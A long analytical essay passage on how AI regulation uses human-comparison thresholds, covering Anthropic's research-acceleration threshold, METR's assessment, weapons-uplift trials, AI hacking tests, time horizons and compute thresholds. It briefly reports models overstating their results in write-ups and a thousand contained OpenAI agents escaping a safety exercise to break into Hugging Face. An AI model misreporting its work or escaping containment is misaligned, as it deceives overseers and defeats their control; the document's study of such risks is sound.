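- Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

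Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

Anthropic needed several attempts to define this threshold. The February text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could also take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself. Doubling researchers' productivity would much less than double progress, because they would still have to share the same computers.

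The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools doubled it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might continue rather than speed up. That is reasonable for a rule meant to catch runaway acceleration. A company that depended on AI for half of its progress would still be exposed to sabotage by its own models, but the policy has a separate threshold for that.

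Anthropic's threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, according to the company's changelog. Whether AI can replace a junior researcher is a poor guide to that onset. A laboratory could double its pace of research while every model still failed at some part of the junior job. It could also replace its junior staff and gain little speed because experiments still had to wait for computers. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.

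The acceleration route still uses a human benchmark, but the benchmark is now a whole field of people working without much help from AI. This solves the problem of uneven ability, because nobody has to list the tasks in a researcher's job. But nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked in 2026 without AI.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 mix the same two kinds of yardstick, people and pace.

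| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Fully automating the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |
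| Anthropic | None | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of progress |

OpenAI's mid-career engineer is a more practical reference human than Anthropic's junior researcher was, because the model only has to help as much as the engineer would, even if it can't do the engineer's job. A model that is very good at debugging but bad at planning could qualify if the debugging saves enough time. But to apply the test strictly, OpenAI would have to give some of its researchers a good human assistant and measure how much faster they work. The fixed date helps, because researchers in 2026 can't provide a fair comparison if they have forgotten how to work without AI.

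The pace thresholds also differ in size. A company that tripled its rate of progress would meet Anthropic's standard if AI was responsible, and surely DeepMind's too, but would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum based on the rate of progress. An auditor would choose a measure of AI progress, work out its past trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They argue that this would cover the wording of all three companies' thresholds, while leaving each company free to set a stricter rule.

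OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, although OpenAI still applied the critical cyber threshold to Astra in September.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has often asked its own employees how much its models help them. The questions have varied, and so have the people answering.

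| Survey | Who answered | What Anthropic asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Effect on their own productivity | About 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 heavy users | Effect on their own productivity, and whether the model had crossed the research threshold | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times; none thought it had crossed the threshold |
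| System card for Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | None thought so |
| Poll on Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Output compared with working without AI | Median about 4 times |
| October 2026 polls | Staff voting by emoji on Slack | Speed at their own work with the best internal model | Mean about 12 times |

Anthropic (2025) combined the August 2025 survey with 53 interviews. The State of AI reports the poll of 130 people. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports the Slack votes, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

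The two system-card surveys asked about the threshold itself, but both were tiny. Even if the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 had been a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with as many as 17% of staff believing that the model could replace a junior colleague. METR criticised this survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic's report had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

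People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Commenters on *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, doubted Anthropic's survey figures for this reason. The tools have improved a lot since that trial, so it doesn't show how much they help now, but people may well still overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

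Counting output avoids asking for opinions, but the counts are hard to interpret. Kwa, a researcher at METR, modelled what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output might imply. One argument in the discussion of that model was that if researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and that work was a strict bottleneck, total code could at most double. An eightfold rise would mean that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code adds little. When code is easier to produce, people can test ideas they would once have skipped, but good ideas don't become more common.

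### METR's assessment

Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, examine the question inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

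Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

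METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. AI's share matters because Anthropic's threshold compares progress both with the past and with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before, so the actual rate is only about 1.6 times the rate without AI. With AI's share at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double the rate without AI. METR's "about twice as fast" therefore doesn't show by itself that Anthropic had met its threshold.

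The evidence is also hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, though also convenient for Anthropic. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews.

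An earlier disagreement shows what redaction can hide. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but in the unredacted version, according to Brinsa, the company conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so applying a threshold of 2 requires judgement whenever the estimate is close.

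### How the findings fit together

Staff felt they worked 12 times faster, models improved about twice as fast, and the same models were still poor at inventing new methods. These findings can all be true because they describe different things.

Bottlenecks explain most of the gap between 12 and 2. Suppose half of the time needed to improve a model goes on staff's own work and half on waiting for training runs and computers. If AI makes the staff's half 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its original time, making it 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, and the staff's own estimates may be too high, but large individual gains can easily produce only a modest overall gain.

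Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a good reason for caution. If Claude had done that share without taking any human time and had helped with nothing else, the company could have done 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. The rest of the acceleration would have to come from Claude helping with work that people led, or from causes other than AI.

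Leading a piece of work is also different from having an important new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

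METR's findings are consistent with this. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though staff described early signs of such contributions. AI can speed up a laboratory's research even without them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If one idea in 50 works and a team goes from testing 50 a month to 100, it finds twice as many improvements, even if every idea comes from a person.

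Epoch AI's test is therefore better evidence about the substitution route in Anthropic's policy than about the acceleration route. A company that couldn't rely on its models for new methods would struggle to replace all its researchers, but it might already have doubled its pace. However, the test covered only one method, and the two models with the clearest results were not the newest. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

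### The threshold Anthropic met by expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the research threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier it had written only that it might imminently meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) quotes these statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and reports finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

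In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This statement and the one above can both be correct, despite appearing to contradict each other, because the card concerns one model, while the acceleration route concerns the company's rate of progress and allows for expectations. But a reader who knew only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position.

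Letting expectations trigger a threshold is better than waiting for proof. A benchmark score measures research that people and models have already finished, so a rule based on scores alone would always take effect late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But nobody outside the company can check its forecasts. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions prevented METR from describing the forecasts METR had seen.

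The policy lists several things Anthropic will do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- examine Claude's behaviour systematically, including by studying the model's internal workings
- make its own testers better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses
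- publish risk reports on all of this, subject to outside review

Some of this work was under way or finished before the announcement. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal for its internal testers on 6 October. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

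The policy is unclear about whether an outside review is now compulsory. It requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has concluded that it met the threshold as a company, but not that any particular model did. It would be odd if that finding triggered everything else but not this requirement, and Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by rewriting one sentence. In practice, METR had already reviewed the relevant part of the August report.

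Nothing in the list requires Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy moved the most demanding measures, such as security against the best-equipped states, into recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

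The policy still promises a delay if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Before continuing, Anthropic would need a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. But clear evidence that competitors are behind would be hard to find, because OpenAI's president had said in September that he believed his company had reached AGI.

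Anthropic's declaration was probably easier to make because it mainly committed the company to work it had already planned. Under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have transferred valuable rights, so both companies had a strong interest in the answer. A company is more likely to be honest about whether it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are limited, but such a threshold also does less to slow the company down.

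### Weapons and the novice

The main weapons thresholds are based on uplift, which is the difference in performance between people who have the model's help and similar people who don't. If 10% of novices complete a task without AI and 25% complete it with AI, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model's score against an expert is only indirect evidence of uplift, because a model can know a lot about biology and still be unable to teach a beginner to use a pipette.

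Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar threshold for help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the help would cause additional harm on a severe scale.

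OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents the drift that can occur when testers compare each new system only with the last one. It also makes experiments harder to run, because testers can't easily limit volunteers to the internet as it was in 2021.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest direct test. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either.

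The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline figures make it seem. So few people finished that the data roughly fit anything from a 9-point drop in the success rate to a 6-point rise, which would nearly double it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. As with Microsoft's claim about translation, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one, and this trial couldn't rule out a dangerous amount of uplift.

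Companies had also released stronger models by the time this trial was published, because a trial with physical laboratory work takes months to run and more months to analyse. Researchers can shorten the delay by testing novices on written plans instead, but a novice who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out.

Companies have therefore sometimes applied safeguards before establishing that a model needed them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same approach to biology with its ChatGPT agent two months later. The main drawback of this caution is that the models refuse some requests from legitimate biologists.

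A trial of this kind also measures only part of the danger. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence about *P*. If AI doubled the number of attempts by making an attack seem feasible to more people, expected harm would double even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is still too limited to support a numerical threshold.

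Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon again depends on whether a model could replace a person, in this case one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom the policy suggests there might be hundreds. The policy imagines the user as a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes, and the weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model could therefore meet the threshold by supplying only the expertise that the team lacks, even if it were worse than its users at everything else.

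It would be unethical to test this directly by giving some teams a specialist and others a model and seeing which of them built a weapon. Testers have to use harmless tasks that call for similar expertise, then judge how much of the specialist's contribution those tasks capture. There are only a few hundred such specialists, and they are also the people best placed to make that judgement.

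## Systems that are superhuman, subhuman and unlike people at once

OpenAI could put GPT-6 Astra under its strictest hacking safeguards without deciding whether the model was also a good translator or manager. A trigger based on general ability requires that wider judgement, and it gives useful warning only if a system's abilities rise roughly together, which is not the case for the AI systems of 2026.

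### Danger before parity, and skill without danger

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and planted no weaknesses in it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, with a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

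The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. Twelve attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But a much lower rate would still worry a company's defenders, because an attacker who fails can spend another $168 and try again.

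Models of this generation were still worse than people at much ordinary work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

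A ban on systems that match people at every cognitive task would therefore not have covered GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks does. OpenAI defines that threshold by what a model can do to well-defended systems without human help, with no comparison to human performance.

Even within hacking, a model's abilities don't always follow a human order of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on one set of challenges, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63% on those labelled easy, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, and solved none of the elite ones. A tester who stopped after the medium challenges, expecting the model to do worse on the hard ones, would have underestimated it.

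Attackers can also do harm with much weaker systems. In September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about, often with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A trigger that applied only to systems better at hacking than a skilled person would have missed these attacks.

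Chess programs are superhuman but pose no danger, because their skill has no use outside the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. A rule that counted the tasks at which a system beats people would give chess the same weight as hacking into a power company.

### A missing skill can arrive overnight

Language models are mediocre chess players on their own. But computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that a model that can search the web and run code could download a chess program and immediately become superhuman. The same model would therefore test as a weak player or as better than any human, depending on whether the tester allowed internet access.

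The same thing has happened with hacking. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, which is software that directs a model and connects it to tools, then closed the gap between Mythos and other models. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) concludes that officials should increasingly judge the risk of the full system, including its harness, tools and freedom to act, because a model tested alone looks much safer than it is.

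The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a finding that just raising a test's cap on computing, which lets the model work for longer, changes the model's measured ability and even how fast AI appears to be improving.

A restrictive trigger that requires human-level performance in every domain is especially awkward because somebody could supply the last missing skill in an afternoon. Regulators would then have no time between the first sign of parity and its arrival.

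### Why one person is the wrong unit

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one mathematician would work in 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

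No sensible reference human exists for this. One mathematician would achieve very little in 88 hours and couldn't live for 440 years. Ten thousand mathematicians with only 88 hours would spend much of that time finding out what the others were doing. The fairest comparison is probably with the whole field, which had worked on the problem for decades. But "a human" or "an expert" in a law wouldn't naturally be read as an entire profession.

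The figure of 440 years is also misleading because an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a security task that might take an expert about 12 hours, which makes it about 70 times as fast. At that ratio, the Navier–Stokes agents would have done the equivalent of more than 30,000 years of human work. But the ratio comes from one task that the model completed, and many of the 10,000 agents may have repeated one another's work or followed ideas that led nowhere.

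Hours also don't add up the way this arithmetic assumes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems aren't a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out and finish in an hour. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Adding agents helps much more with work that splits into separate problems.

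Copies of a single model also share everything they learned in training, so they tend to fail at the same things. Ten thousand mathematicians have had different teachers and made different mistakes, so one may notice what the others missed.

METR's results for GPT-5 give some idea of how strong this effect is. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if each run had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would fail all six on only one task in 64.

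Suppose a large number of copies of the model attempt the mixed tasks, each succeeding half of the time, and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer.

| Attempts at each task | Solved if attempts were independent | Solved with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 67% |

The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because the model might solve a task it failed six times if it had many more attempts. Some of the tasks may also be unusually hard for people. But extra copies of the model add less than extra workers would if their mistakes were independent.

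Shared errors matter most when many copies do the same job at once. If 1,000 accountants work independently and each has a 2% chance of misreading a new tax rule, about 20 will get it wrong. If they are replaced by 1,000 copies of a system that has a 1% chance of misreading it, and every copy reads it the same way, usually none will get it wrong, but one time in 100 all of them will. Any test of a single copy would show half an accountant's error rate, yet the system adds a risk that the accountants never posed, that every client's return is wrong in the same year. The strange errors of driverless cars raise the same concern, because a whole fleet can share one fault.

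Having copies check one another doesn't remove the problem. If *n* checkers make errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts is only as informative as averaging those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. With a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent checkers. A developer can lower the correlation by using different models, but models trained on much the same text may still share many errors. A regulator who approves a system for use in large numbers should therefore ask how it fails when all of its copies fail together, which no comparison with one person can reveal.

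### When the human baseline runs out

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI ability in human terms as systems pass people on shorter tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long their successful attempts take, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the professionals take, at which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding. It doesn't measure how long the agent works.

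METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *P* is one half.

The choice of 50% matters. If β is set to 1 for simplicity, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% chance of success on 10-hour tasks, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work and a regulator who worries about a single successful attack would draw very different conclusions from the same curve. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

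By November 2026, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length, or time horizon, was doubling every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from The Information. A week-long horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's professionals are new to each task, like freelance contractors, and an employee who knew the project would be faster. Most of the original tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which much office work lacks. And because METR averages only successful attempts, the horizon doesn't show how often people fail.

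The measure nearly ran out of tasks earlier in the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR stopped giving precise figures when Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours, according to The Decoder. Its November update, whose title notes that AI abilities "are getting harder to measure", added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

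Longer tasks solve this only for a while. If METR wanted 20 tasks that each take a person a year, with three people attempting each, it would need 120,000 hours of work, or $12 million at $100 an hour. The work would also take a year, during which horizons would grow tenfold if they kept doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra notes that testers therefore often estimate how long people would need for long tasks, which makes the results noisier. Problems that no person has ever solved have no human completion time to measure.

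The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. A law that set its limit at ten times some human duration could be strict or lenient depending on the duration chosen.

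### The people change too

Many people now use AI in their work, so testers have to decide which people to measure against and which AI those people use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If that holds for other work, a baseline of people using the older model was out of date once the newer one was available, because people could then work nearly twice as fast.

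People working without AI may meanwhile get worse, as the Polish doctors seem to have done at finding bowel growths. In the same year, an unchanged AI system could then fall behind people who use newer AI and pull ahead of people who use none. If a law referred only to "human performance", the system could count as either above or below it.

Fixing the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does for weapons, avoids this problem for safety thresholds. A fixed date works badly for medicine, because a patient's alternative is the doctor available today, with that doctor's current tools and skills.

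### Will the gaps close?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI's abilities will probably remain very uneven as they improve. If she is right, this unevenness will be a lasting problem for lawmakers. Current training methods give one reason to agree with her. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, has greatly improved AI at maths and coding, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as it is in choosing a new direction for research.

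Claude Mythos 5.2 fits that pattern. METR (2026) found it substantially better than an earlier Claude model at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the numerical definition of AGI with Hendrycks, was more optimistic about the gaps. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes closing them as mostly a matter of ordinary research and engineering. A year later, some gaps had narrowed, including the one in computer use, but METR's tests of judgement suggest that others had not.

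Toner and Khoja could both be right, because AI's strong abilities keep improving while its weak ones catch up. METR has found that time horizons grow at similar rates in different fields but from very different starting points. If AI's horizon in one field were 100 times shorter than in another, and both doubled every 3.6 months, the weaker field would need about two years to reach the stronger one's present level. By then, the stronger field's horizon would also be 100 times longer. The first system to match people at everything would therefore be far beyond them at most things. A ban that began only then would come years after AI had passed people in its strongest fields.

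### Is AGI a milestone?

Kapoor and Narayanan think it is a mistake to wait for general parity. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear bomb, which was a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

They argue that nobody could be sure when artificial general intelligence had arrived, because every type of definition fails. OpenAI's definition, based on "most economically valuable work", describes the economy as much as the system, so nobody could apply it until businesses had widely adopted the system. Definitions based on real understanding require observing what happens inside a model, which is difficult. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that do well on tests and disappoint elsewhere.

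They also expect the effects to come slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy because businesses had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. Workers would meanwhile move to tasks that AI couldn't yet do, so the meaning of "most work" would keep changing.

Their argument about safety distinguishes capability, the capacity to solve a given task, from power, the ability to change the world. People decide how much power a system gets. A system that knew more medicine than anyone still couldn't do a medical researcher's job if nobody let it run experiments on patients. An announcement of AGI should therefore have no consequences for business, policy or safety. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises them as arguing that AGI isn't "a clear or actionable threshold".

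Events in 2026 partly support them. OpenAI's president announced that he thought the company had reached AGI, but this gave officials nothing definite to act on. The British attacks also fit their distinction, because organisations that had fixed the known weaknesses were much less exposed to the same AI.

Hacking doesn't fit their account of slow adoption, though. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a criminal can use a new model the day it appears, without retraining anyone or asking a regulator. In April 2026 a model completed the AI Security Institute's easier network for the first time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two models were completing a much harder network on every attempt. People also don't always get to decide how much power a system has. During a safety exercise, a thousand or more agents that OpenAI had meant to contain escaped and broke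 into Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan allow that AI might speed up its own development without limit, and they support early-warning systems for this. They add that a system could count as AGI while being nowhere near that point, or reach it without being AGI. Anthropic gave a warning of this sort when it found that its research threshold had been met, although models still failed at much of the judgement that research requires. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that governments revise their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research. A finding of general parity would be much less useful to them in deciding what to do.

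### Replacement and oversight

The best defence of parity as a trigger is that human level still marks the points at which a system can replace people and escape their supervision, however uneven its abilities are.

Replacement is the easier of these to defend, provided that the comparison covers a whole job. Epoch AI tried several models on its own work, including the two with the best results on its index of AI abilities, and they weren't good enough to employ, though they would have seemed ready if judged by a benchmark. Cost matters too, and Anthropic's threshold for replacing its researchers takes it into account. But superior performance doesn't always lead to replacement. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, even though programs have been able to beat every human for years.

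Human parity is a less suitable trigger for oversight, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. The Navier–Stokes solution came with a proof that a computer can verify step by step, so mathematicians can trust the result even though none of them had found it. The AI far surpassed people on this problem, but they could still decide whether to accept its work.

Oversight can also fail long before systems reach human parity. If each of 10,000 agents wrote one page of analysis an hour for 88 hours, they would produce 880,000 pages. A person reading 20 pages an hour, full time, would need 22 years to read them all. The reader couldn't check every page even if each were worse than what they would have written themselves. Using more copies of the same model to check the pages would help less than it seems to, since the copies would tend to miss the same errors.

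A regulator could test directly whether people can oversee a system by planting known errors in its output and counting how many the human reviewers find in the time they normally have. Reviewers who find 95 out of 100 can still supervise the system and reviewers who find 40 can't, whether or not the system is better than they are at the work.

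## Compute, capability tests and deployment context as alternatives

Legislators can regulate AI without comparing machines with people. They can base a law on the amount of computing used to train a model, tests for a particular dangerous ability, what people use the system for, or the developer's size. They have tried all four, and recent laws on frontier models usually combine at least two.

### Training compute

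The EU's AI Act puts extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American measures usually set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used that figure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 also use it, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The FRONTIER Act would do the same.

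A developer has to budget for compute before it starts training, so it knows in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. This is the threshold's main advantage over human parity, which nobody can measure until the model exists. But models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability.

Better algorithms are one reason a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, cites a study in which the computing needed for a given score at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two and a half years and 10²⁴ in five. A law that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would then not cover models that could do the same things with a hundredth of the computing.

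As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed a fixed compute threshold each year, including some whose models are far behind the best. A threshold that nobody updates will therefore cover too many unremarkable models, and it will also miss capable models trained with less compute. The European Commission can amend its threshold to address both problems. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the threshold, which would release harmless models from the rules but could not bring in dangerous small ones.

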